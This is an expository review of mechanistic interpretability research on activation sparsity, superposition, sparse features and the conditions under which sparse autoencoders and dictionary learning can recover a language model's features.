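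In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many units could be removed from language models whose activations contain no exact zeros. For each input, they set the smallest values in every feed-forward layer to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's average accuracy on a set of tasks. The share was 52% for Llama 3.1 8B, and in the Gemma 3 family it rose with size, from 50% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 74% for the 27-billion-parameter one. Even the largest Gemma model still uses about 5,600 units per layer for each input.

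These figures measure how well a network tolerates the removal of values, and even a dense code can tolerate losing many small ones. If a layer's values followed a Gaussian distribution, which is not sparse by kurtosis, removing the smallest half would take away only 7% of their total squared size, and removing the smallest 74% would take away about 26%. Szatkowski and colleagues could also remove 51% of the values entering the feed-forward layers of the largest Gemma model, although no activation function has pushed these towards zero. The 74% figure for the units is better evidence that activity is concentrated in a minority of them, but it does not show that the others are inactive.

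Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. For each word or word fragment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Szatkowski and colleagues also tested, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer and skips the other 94% or so of its expert units. Its designers chose that share, so it is not evidence about how rare features are in text.

### Separate evidence for rare features

Even a unit that is silent on most inputs may not represent a rare feature. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied, one unit responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If each made up 1% of the text and they never overlapped, the unit would be active on only 4% of inputs and still be polysemantic. Bricken also credits a colleague, Brian Chen, with showing that units were still polysemantic in models he had trained in which units typically fired alone.

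Sparse firing and sparse features therefore need separate evidence. A count of active units doesn't show how rare a layer's features are. The rotated layer of 100 units had rare features and almost no silent units, while the ViT networks trained on random pixels had mostly silent units and no natural features to detect. Researchers have to measure a feature's rarity by counting how often it occurs in the data, as Prieto and colleagues could for words. They also have to change the data while keeping the rest of training the same, as Li and colleagues did, to learn how much the data contribute to sparse firing.

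## Why a network trained without a sparsity penalty might still hold sparse features

A layer's activations can be sparse sums of feature directions even when nearly all of its units are active on every input. The rotated layer of 100 units was an invented example. The case for expecting the same of real networks, which nobody trained to be sparse, rests on four premises:

1. The features that are useful for the network's task are rare in the data.
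2. Training makes the network represent many of these features.
3. The network represents them by adding directions, one per feature, each scaled by the feature's value.
4. The activation contains little else.

If all four hold, an activation equals Wz plus a small remainder, and z has few nonzero entries on any one input. Each activation is then close to a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, which is what dictionary learning assumes. The argument doesn't require a sparsity penalty. It covers only whether such a sum exists, and finding it is a separate problem.

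### Features that are rare and features that are nearly always present

Simple counting supports the premise that features are rare. Each position in a text has exactly one current word, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the features "the current word is X" have an average p of 1/50,000 whatever the text is about, although words like "the" are far more common. Any property with many mutually exclusive values, such as the kind of object at a given spot in a photograph, produces rare features in the same way. Graham and Field's comparison of filter responses to a photograph and to noise also supports the premise for images.

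Other useful features are present almost all the time. To predict a full stop, for example, a language model has to track how far it is into the sentence, and this distance exists at every position in a text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for such features in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens (words or word fragments).

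Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of how SAEs are trained. They removed the part of the activations that lay in the dense latents' directions, and a new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still had many. If the training procedure alone had created dense latents, it should have done so in both cases.

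Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so it needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, or affect how certain the model is about its next prediction.

Dense latents are few, but they account for a noticeable share of the activity. Near the model's output, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress words starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents in that layer, which implies about 105 in total, or 0.6% of a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Since each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token has at least ten active dense latents.

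It is unknown how many dense latents in sparse autoencoders correspond to truly dense features. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Still, some features, such as position in a sentence, are inherently dense. In the toy models of superposition, a feature like this would get its own dimension or be dropped, because if it shared a dimension, it would interfere with other features on nearly every input. A more accurate premise is that most useful features are rare but a few are not.

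### Four shapes and four colours

Whether features are rare also depends on how the data is described. Suppose every image contains one object, which has one of four shapes and one of four colours, and all 16 combinations are equally common. If each combination, such as "blue triangle", is a feature, then each feature appears in 1/16 of the images. If each shape and each colour is a feature, each appears in 1/4 of them. The object can also be identified by four yes-or-no features, two for its shape and two for its colour, and each of these is present in half of the images.

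| List of features | Number of features | Active on each image | p for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 16 | 1 | 6.25% |
| Separate shapes and colours | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 4 | 2 on average | 50% |

An object can be identified exactly by its combination of shape and colour, by its shape and colour listed separately, or by its answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, so the images alone do not determine how rare "the features" are. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, a given combination would occur 0.01% of the time and a given shape or colour 1% of the time, while the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question would be "yes" about half the time.

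The activations may not distinguish between the first two lists either. If the direction for "blue triangle" is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "triangle", both lists describe the same activations. An analyst's L1 penalty would then favour the combinations, as it favoured the diagonal in the three-element dictionary.

The choice of which features to list matters more when images contain two objects. Klindt and colleagues point out that adding up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a blue triangle with a red square as for a blue square with a red triangle. To tell these scenes apart, a network needs more than separate shapes and colours, perhaps directions for combinations. If the two objects always differ in both shape and colour, each separate feature is present in half of the images, but each combination in only one in eight.

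So the premise that features are rare is partly a claim about which features a particular network uses. Counting how often words or objects appear in data supports the premise only if the network's features resemble them.

### Features or training examples?

In the toy models, overlapping directions add little loss when features seldom occur together, which is a reason to expect networks to represent many rare features. There is also evidence that networks learn features they were not trained to predict. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, trained image networks only to name an object's category, then predicted other properties from the activations. On a benchmark of simple 3D shapes, the predicted size of the object had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the raw pixels.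 On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the correlations for the angle of elevation were 0.79 and 0.15.

These results lack a comparison with an untrained network, which might also make some properties easier to read. The layers had 512 units and the images varied in only a few ways, so the experiment doesn't show what a network keeps when units are scarce. Networks drop a lot when that happens. In the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, for example, more than half of the vocabulary could not be recovered well.

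A network with limited data may also learn something other than features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the ReLU toy model on a fixed set of examples instead of an endless supply. Each of the 10,000 features was present in one input in a thousand, so an input contained about ten. The network had to compress each input into two units.

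With a small training set, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network represented each example with its own direction instead of representing the features that made up the examples. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the rest were mostly not represented. At intermediate sizes, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and the loss on new inputs rose before falling again.

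A training example is a kind of rare feature. In a set of 1,000 examples, each one makes up a thousandth of the data, which is as rare as each true feature was in this experiment. Examples also never occur together, whereas about ten true features occur at once. The reasons for expecting a network to superpose rare features therefore apply even more strongly to memorised examples.

The second premise can therefore fail while the conclusion still holds, at least on the training data. The memorising network's activations are as sparse as possible, since each is a single element from a list of examples. A dictionary that recovered this list perfectly would contain nothing about the features.

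In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that the change happened in models with two units once the training set contained each feature about ten times, even when the features' frequencies differed a lot. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. If the same threshold held for a language model trained on a trillion tokens, only features rarer than about one token in 100 billion would fall below it. But Jermyn found a less regular pattern in wider models, so this extrapolation is very rough.

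Duplicates make memorisation more likely. Jermyn added one example five times to a training set of 30,000, which was large enough for the network to learn five features. The repeated example replaced one of them. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of those examples and no features. A language model may therefore hold both general features and directions for passages it has seen many times, and both kinds of direction are rarely in use.

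### From classification to directions

A network could represent rare features in many ways besides adding directions. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained to classify must represent the causes of its data linearly.

Their theorem assumes that each input comes from d hidden causes, called latent variables, which are unrelated to an SAE's latents and form a vector z of length 1. Each class has its own vector v, also of length 1, and z clusters around v for inputs of that class, with a probability density proportional to e^(κ v·z). A larger κ gives a tighter cluster. An unknown continuous function turns z into the input, such as an image, and always turns different vectors into different inputs. The network consists of an encoder, which turns the input into d numbers, and a linear classifier, which assigns a probability to each class from these numbers.

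The training loss is *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. According to the theorem, if the encoder and classifier together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, the encoder's output is a linear function of z.

The proof can be understood through the log-odds of two classes, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the classes are equally common, Bayes's rule gives log-odds for classes 1 and 2 of

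κ(v₁ − v₂)·z

The true log-odds between any two classes are linear in z. The network's log-odds are linear in the encoder's output, because the classifier is linear. At the lowest possible loss, the network's probabilities are correct, so its log-odds must equal the true log-odds for every pair of classes. If the class vectors point in enough different directions, this is possible only if the encoder's output is a linear function of z.

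For example, let κ be 10 and let three classes have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). An input with z = (0.6, 0.8) has log-odds of 10 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −2 for class 1 against class 2, and of 10 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 12 for class 1 against class 3. These two log-odds determine z. A network that gets all the probabilities right must therefore keep both variables in a form that a linear classifier can use.

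In simulations that met the assumptions, with 100 classes, a linear readout recovered five latent variables with an R² of 99.8%. The R² fell to 97.2% for ten variables and 82.1% for 20, so training did not always reach the solution the theorem describes. Reizinger and colleagues also tested two large image classifiers on properties that people labelled in photographs. Linear readouts predicted most of the properties better than chance, which is a much weaker result than the theorem's exact linear relation. Some properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, could also be read from raw pixels or an untrained network.

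The theorem concerns dense rather than sparse features. A vector that varies smoothly over a sphere practically never has an entry of exactly zero, so all the latent variables are active on every input. The encoder also has d outputs for d variables. In superposition there are fewer outputs than variables, so a linear classifier could not match the log-odds for every pair of classes, and the proof would not apply.

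Klindt and colleagues use this theorem for the linear step of their framework, which also assumes that the causes are sparse and outnumber the units. They acknowledge both mismatches with the theorem and leave them as open problems. So the theorem makes linear representation plausible but does not prove it for a layer in superposition.

### Adding an elephant to a pink ball

Direct tests can partly make up for the gap in the theory. A continuous function is linear if its output for a combined input always equals the sum of its outputs for the parts, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether the activations for an elephant and a pink ball add up to the activation for the two together. They roughly did. Those pictures came from an image generator, so the researchers repeated the test with real photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two together, and the activations again roughly added up. Subtracting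 the activation for a plain ball from the activation for a pink ball, then adding the activation for an elephant, also gave approximately the activation for a pink elephant.

The test measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their length. A network that averaged the activations of the two objects would score as well as one that added them, because a sum and an average point in the same direction. In an averaging network, however, the elephant's contribution would halve whenever a ball appeared beside it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that each object has its own direction than that its contribution stays the same size.

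Adding two activations also tends to cancel what is peculiar to each picture, which could make the sum more similar to almost any third picture. The effect does not appear in raw pixels, which is some evidence against this explanation. Comparing the sum with pictures of unrelated pairs of objects would be a stricter check.

In language models, some directions do not have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues found a pair of opposite latents that seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model's activations along this pair's direction and ten similar ones, then asked a language model which of the pair's two concepts the resulting text fitted better. Its verdict was "unclear" in 2–5% of cases when the concepts came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages.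 Such a direction may work like a temporary label for whatever the text is about. The activation could still be a sum of directions, but this kind of direction would not correspond to the same property of the input in every context.

### Days of the week

Some features might need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation allows it to be split into independent features or into features that are active one at a time. Latitude and longitude together take two dimensions, but they are reducible because they can be split into two independent features. A dog's breed also takes several dimensions, but it is reducible because it can be split into one feature per breed, with only one active at a time.

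Engels et al. (2024) searched for irreducible features by grouping similar SAE directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months lay in order around circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Engels and colleagues keep the idea of a sparse sum. In their revised version of the superposition hypothesis, each feature has a small subspace instead of a single direction, the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and few features are active at once. This revision changes the wording of the third premise more than its role in the argument.

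Even the weekdays may not need the revision. If the circle were continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At an early layer, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on the model's output. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

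In sentences that named both a day and an hour, earlier hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and later hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

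If there are only seven positions, an ordinary linear representation can describe them. Each day is a rare feature with its own direction, and the seven directions happen to lie in a plane. Sharing a plane causes little interference, because only one day is named at any position in a text. This description would not explain the circular order, but Prieto and colleagues found that co-occurrence in text can produce a circle of months.

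Other properties are continuous in the world, and the case for curved sets is stronger for them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B form smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation between two values changed the model's output smoothly. They report the same for weekdays, which seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues. The choice of layer might explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened near the output.

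Bhalla and colleagues study a model in which each activation is a sum of points from a few curved sets, although they do not claim that real networks follow it exactly. A dictionary of directions can still describe such data sparsely by covering each curve with many short pieces. For example, points might be spread evenly around a circle, with a dictionary of 20 evenly spaced directions. If each point uses only the nearest direction, the average squared error is about 0.8% of the points' squared length, so one active element per point is almost enough.

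SAEs do something like this in practice. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points from a circle, which could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active less often. It warns that an SAE may do this at the expense of learning rarer features. Activations can therefore be approximately sparse sums of directions even when features are curved. But those directions may represent arbitrary pieces of one feature, such as a narrow range of temperatures, and the number of pieces depends on the size of the analyst's dictionary.

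### What dictionaries leave unexplained

The fourth premise is that the activation contains little besides these features. Researchers usually test this by measuring how much of the activations' variance an SAE can reconstruct. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these scores, though often high, can be very misleading.

Many language models have a few units with enormous values at certain positions. Early layers produce these values, which draw attention to those positions. As a result, a single direction can hold 70–99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. If it holds 99.9%, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs only that direction still explains 99.9% of the variance. Delisle and Tan therefore also measured the error outside this direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the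 variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of this remaining variance unexplained. PCA with 64 components left more, so the sparse description captures structure that PCA misses. When they removed the dominant direction before training, the unexplained share fell by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. Their SAEs were fairly small, with four times as many latents as dimensions, and were trained on only 5 million tokens. A larger dictionary might explain considerably more.

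Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how the reconstruction error of SAEs changes as their dictionaries grow. For SAEs of many sizes, trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they used a linear map to predict the error on each input from the original activation. The map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers they examined most closely, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less total error but about the same nonlinear error.

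They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error does not consist of ordinary features that the SAE has yet to learn. The linear map's low accuracy would not be enough to conclude this. Suppose a dictionary misses features that carry 20% of the variance, and these point in the same mix of directions as the features it has found. The best linear map then predicts only 20% of the error's variance, because it can't separate the missing features from the others. The other 80% would count as nonlinear, even though it came entirely from ordinary features.

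The constancy of the nonlinear error is better evidence. In this example, that error is 16% of the total variance when 20% is missing, and it should fall to 9% when a wider dictionary reduces the missing share to 10%. Engels and colleagues saw no such fall in the middle layers, but saw a slight one in some others.

Their further tests support the same conclusion, but the differences are small. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear part of the error and 54% when trained on the linear part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. A better algorithm for choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

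Engels and colleagues put each part of the error back into the model and measured how much the model's predictions recovered. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size. So the nonlinear error contains something that the model uses and that wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents do not capture. It could be curved features that the SAE covers badly, features that interact instead of adding up, or dense components that need more latents than the limit allows.

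### The weakest step

The premise that activations contain little else is the weakest of the four, because measurements on language models count against it most directly. If activations contained nothing else, the unexplained part should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow, but in the middle layers much of it seems not to. There is good evidence that the other three premises hold for many features, though they need qualifications: some useful features are dense, a network may store examples or drop features, and the theorem for linear representation doesn't cover superposition.

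How much this matters depends on how the remainder is distributed. Suppose it makes up 20% of an activation's squared length and is spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions, so that only 0.01% lies along any one direction. If 50 active features share the other 80% equally, and their directions are nearly perpendicular, each contributes 1.6%, or 160 times as much as the remainder along the same direction. The features would be easy to distinguish from the remainder, and sparse sums would still describe most of the activation well. A remainder concentrated in a few directions would also be manageable, because an analyst could remove those directions first, as Delisle and Tan did.

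The difficult case is a remainder that depends on the features, for instance if "blue" shifts the activation differently for a triangle than for a square. An SAE can lower its error by adding latents for such interactions. These latents would rarely be active, and a person might find them easy to interpret, even though the network has no separate feature for them.

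## When dictionary learning can recover sparse features

Suppose a layer's activations are sparse sums, h = Wz, up to a small error. The analyst sees only h and has to work out both the feature directions (the columns of W) and the feature values z on each input. The problem is easier if the analyst already knows the directions.

### Recovery with known directions

When features outnumber units, h = Wz gives m equations for n unknowns, so infinitely many vectors z fit any activation. Requiring z to be sparse can leave only one. Suppose two different vectors, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and W maps it to zero, so some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). The *spark* of W is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark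 is greater than 2k, each activation has at most one description with at most k active features.

The three colour directions from the earlier example add up to zero, so their spark is 3, which guarantees a unique description only when one colour is active. Two active colours were still recoverable because amounts of colour are never negative. If they could be, red at −1 would give the same activation as green and blue both at 1. The spark condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard, which makes the condition impractical to check for large dictionaries.

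Random directions almost certainly have the highest possible spark, m + 1. By this criterion, 200 units are enough to give 100 active features a unique description. But finding that description could require searching through every set of 100 features, and about 10⁴⁴² such sets can be drawn from a million features.

*Compressed sensing*, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, shows that the search becomes practical with more units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the theory's central result. With m of order k log(n/k), there are directions for which we can recover every z with at most k nonzero entries by choosing the vector with the lowest L1 norm among all those that reproduce h exactly. This is a standard optimisation problem, basis pursuit, and suitable random directions work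 with high probability.

The guarantee depends on the *restricted isometry property*, which requires that for every vector v with at most 2k nonzero entries, the squared length of Wv lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the squared length of v, for some small δ. Two sparse vectors then give activations about as far apart as the vectors are, so a small unexplained remainder in the activation causes only a small error in z. Checking that no two directions overlap much is a weaker test. By Shi and colleagues' argument, it can certify recovery only up to about √m active features, or 64 in a layer of 4,096 units.

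The quantity k log(n/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The table gives its value for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factor.

| Active features (k) | Units needed, k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 921 |
| 1,000 | 6,908 |
| 10,000 | 46,052 |

A layer of 4,096 units has room for around 545 active features, so 100 fit easily but 10,000 are far too many. In the simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would lower the limit to about 250. The total number of features matters much less. With 100 active features, increasing the total from one million to ten million raises the number of units the formula gives from 921 to 1,151.

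Whether recovery is possible therefore depends on the sparsity of the data, and a sparsity penalty in the analyst's method cannot make up for too many active features. The formula may also be optimistic for trained networks, because it assumes well-spread directions. In the word-list networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions and tended to occur together, which makes them harder to tell apart.

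### Finding the directions as well

Without sparsity, the activations would not determine the directions. For any invertible n × n matrix M, the directions WM with the values M⁻¹z give the same activations as W with z. Most choices of M make M⁻¹z dense, so requiring sparse values rules them out.

The data can reveal the features' directions, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has four units and each input contains two features. All inputs with features 1 and 2 lie in the plane that contains w₁ and w₂, and all inputs with features 1 and 3 lie in the plane that contains w₁ and w₃. Two planes through the origin of a four-dimensional space normally meet only at the origin, but these two share the line along w₁. An analyst who can find the planes can therefore find each feature's direction from the line where several planes meet.

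Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved a general version in 2006. Their theorem requires a spark greater than 2k, exactly k active features per input, and at least k + 1 sufficiently varied examples of every combination of k features. Under these conditions, only one dictionary of n elements, up to order and scale, can describe every activation using k elements for each. In 2015 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved similar results under several assumptions about how the data arise. When their conditions hold, any algorithm that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit must have found the original dictionary.

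For 100 features with ten active, the guarantee in Aharon's theorem relies on about 190 trillion examples, but an algorithm may need far fewer. Also with ten of 100 features active, and with 47 units, Barin-Pacela and colleagues recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples.

The need for varied combinations is harder to avoid. Suppose two features always occur together. If their values keep a fixed ratio, the activations contain only one fixed mixture of the two directions. If the values vary separately, the data determine the plane that contains both directions, but no other plane crosses it along just one of them, so any two different directions in the plane can describe the data with two active elements. If the values cannot be negative, the data fill only the wedge between the true directions, but any pair of directions that encloses this wedge still works. More data of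 the same kind will not help, because finding the true directions requires inputs that contain one feature without the other.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore assumes that no two elements always occur together. It also assumes that, for any element, two random inputs have some chance of sharing that element and nothing else. The second assumption excludes a feature such as "dog" that never occurs without "animal", since any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal".

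In this case the animal direction is recoverable from animals that are not dogs. But adding the animal and dog directions together gives a single element that describes every dog, whereas the true dictionary needs two. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) cites a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty contains this merged element, so even a perfect optimiser would find the wrong features.

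When every combination of features occurs, the true dictionary is much easier to distinguish. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that any smaller dictionary that still describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many elements on some input.

### Linear readouts and iterative solvers

Even with the right directions, the analyst needs a method for turning an activation into feature values. The simplest is a linear readout, which estimates each feature by multiplying the activation by a fixed set of weights. Garg and colleagues show that a linear readout needs many more units than basis pursuit. Order k² log n units are enough to keep the error on every feature below a fixed ε for every input with k of the n features active, and order (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary.

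The number of units needed grows as k² in the worst case, where all k active features shift a reading in the same direction. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so the error is about k/√m, and keeping it below ε takes about k²/ε² units. Choosing the readout weights separately from the feature directions, or adding a bias and an activation function, does not change this number much.

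For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a linear readout needs about 20,000 units, again without the constant. This figure is an extrapolation, because the proof of the lower bound requires ε to be above √5·k^1.5/√n, which is 2.2 here, while the features lie between −1 and 1. The proof does apply with 30 active features and an ε of 0.5, for which the formulas give about 2,800 units for a linear readout and 310 for basis pursuit.

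An iterative solver such as FISTA adjusts its estimates much like the inner loop of Olshausen and Field's model, in which active elements suppress others that overlap with them. This reduces interference, but the solver has to run again for every input.

### The one-step encoder of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE replaces these iterations with a single step. In its basic form, it computes latents a and a reconstruction ĥ:

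a = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

Training adjusts both sets of weights and biases to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Training keeps them at length 1, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field's algorithm rescales its basis functions.

Other versions control sparsity differently, partly to avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K largest latents on each input. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations from smaller portions of its dictionary, which favors putting general features in the smallest portion. All three normally keep the one-step encoder.

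O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this encoder cannot recover all sparse codes exactly, even when there are enough units for compressed sensing to do so. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*, because the SAE learns one general rule for all inputs instead of solving the problem separately for each one.

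To see why, suppose a ReLU encoder's latent for feature 1 must equal z₁ whenever feature 1 is active. If feature 2 is active too, changing z₂ must not change this latent, so the latent's encoder weights must be perpendicular to feature 2's direction, w₂. If feature 1 can occur with every other feature, the weights must be perpendicular to all the other features' directions. But when features outnumber units, those directions normally span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. With zero weights, the latent would not respond to feature 1 either.

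In the colour example, a colour with red at 0.4 and green at 0.2 gives the activation (0.30, 0.17). An encoder that uses the true colour directions as its weights gets 0.3 for red, 0 for green and −0.3 for blue, which the ReLU turns into 0. It therefore underestimates red and misses green. Basis pursuit with non-negative values recovers 0.4 and 0.2 exactly.

This proof is about exact recovery on every possible input, and the encoder may do much better on typical inputs. Suppose 4,096 units hold a million features in random directions, and 100 features are active with a value of 1. Interference adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.16 to each reading. If the encoder counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, it finds nearly all 100 active features but also reports about 690 absent ones. With a threshold of 0.7, it misses about three active features and reports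 about four absent ones, but it would miss a feature with a value of 0.5 about 90% of the time.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that, in general, closing the gap requires an encoder flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. An encoder with an additional hidden layer can come closer but needs more computation.

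### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when an SAE can fully recover features. Their SAE uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They assume that the features are independent and equally likely to be active. If no two feature directions have a positive overlap, the true directions become an optimal dictionary as S approaches 1, and the only optimal one if the SAE has exactly one latent per feature.

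Both conditions are very restrictive. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, so a layer of 4,096 units could hold no more than 8,192 such features. S must also be so close to 1 that inputs almost never contain two features. If only 1% of the inputs with any active feature are to contain more than one, about 98% of all inputs must contain none. Text doesn't meet this second condition, because every position contains at least a current word.

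For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues give examples in which recovered values shrink or vanish, but not all of these show a weakness of SAEs. In one, three features 120° apart have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation, so no decoder could determine from the activation which set was right. The encoder's only error is that it did not return the sparser set, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

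Without a sparsity penalty or a limit on the latents, the objective also does not favour the true features in a plane over its axes. Cui and colleagues state that the true directions are optimal at any level of sparsity if they form antipodal pairs or regular polygons. But four latents that point both ways along the two axes of a plane reconstruct every activation in it perfectly, whatever the features are. With a one-step encoder, latents along the directions of a polygon do not, so the result for polygons cannot hold once an SAE has four latents for the plane.

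Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a training algorithm called bias adaptation recovers every feature under their assumptions. In their model, each activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative coefficients, and there can be many more features than units. The algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent is neither active too often nor permanently silent. The proof also relies on the SAE being very wide, so that some latents happen to start out favourably aligned with each feature.

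Chen and colleagues' recovery result is compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' impossibility proof. A latent can learn the right direction from inputs where its feature stands out, even if the encoder estimates the feature's value incorrectly on inputs with many active features. The results also rest on different assumptions, since Chen and colleagues prove recovery for a particular statistical model of the data, while the impossibility proof covers all inputs with at most k active features.

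Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without assuming that true features exist. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the elements. The codes must match too, because two runs could learn the same dictionary but activate different elements for the same input. For example, in the earlier dictionary of two axes and their diagonal, (1, 0.2) had two exact codes with two active elements each.

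Nelson and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the restricted isometry property, but only for combinations that the SAE actually uses, so that it can be measured. They prove that codes are then nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is accurate and the combinations are varied enough. Their modified SAEs also allow negative values, so the dictionary no longer needs opposite pairs of elements. These SAEs were more consistent between runs than standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error. However, consistent runs can all make the same mistake, such as learning one merged element for "dog" and "animal", which might happen if "dog" never occurs without "animal".

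### Tests with known features

Researchers can compare learned features with the true ones if they generate the data themselves. The table shows four such tests. In each, the number of units is above k ln(n/k), which is listed in the last column, so compressed sensing gives some reason to expect recovery if the directions are right.

| Test | Features | Units | Active features | k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
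| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 47 | 10 | 23 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | About 8 | 28 |

O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with sparse coding, which solves for each code iteratively. When both had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding's codes matched the true values over 10% better, and its directions were about 10% better. When they gave the methods the true dictionary, an iterative solver that started from the SAE's latents was the most accurate.

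Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the encoder from that of the dictionary. They matched each true feature with a learned one and averaged the correlations between their values, so a perfect score is 1. When given the true directions, FISTA scored at least 0.95 with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features. When given an SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong and a better solver cannot make up for missing ones.

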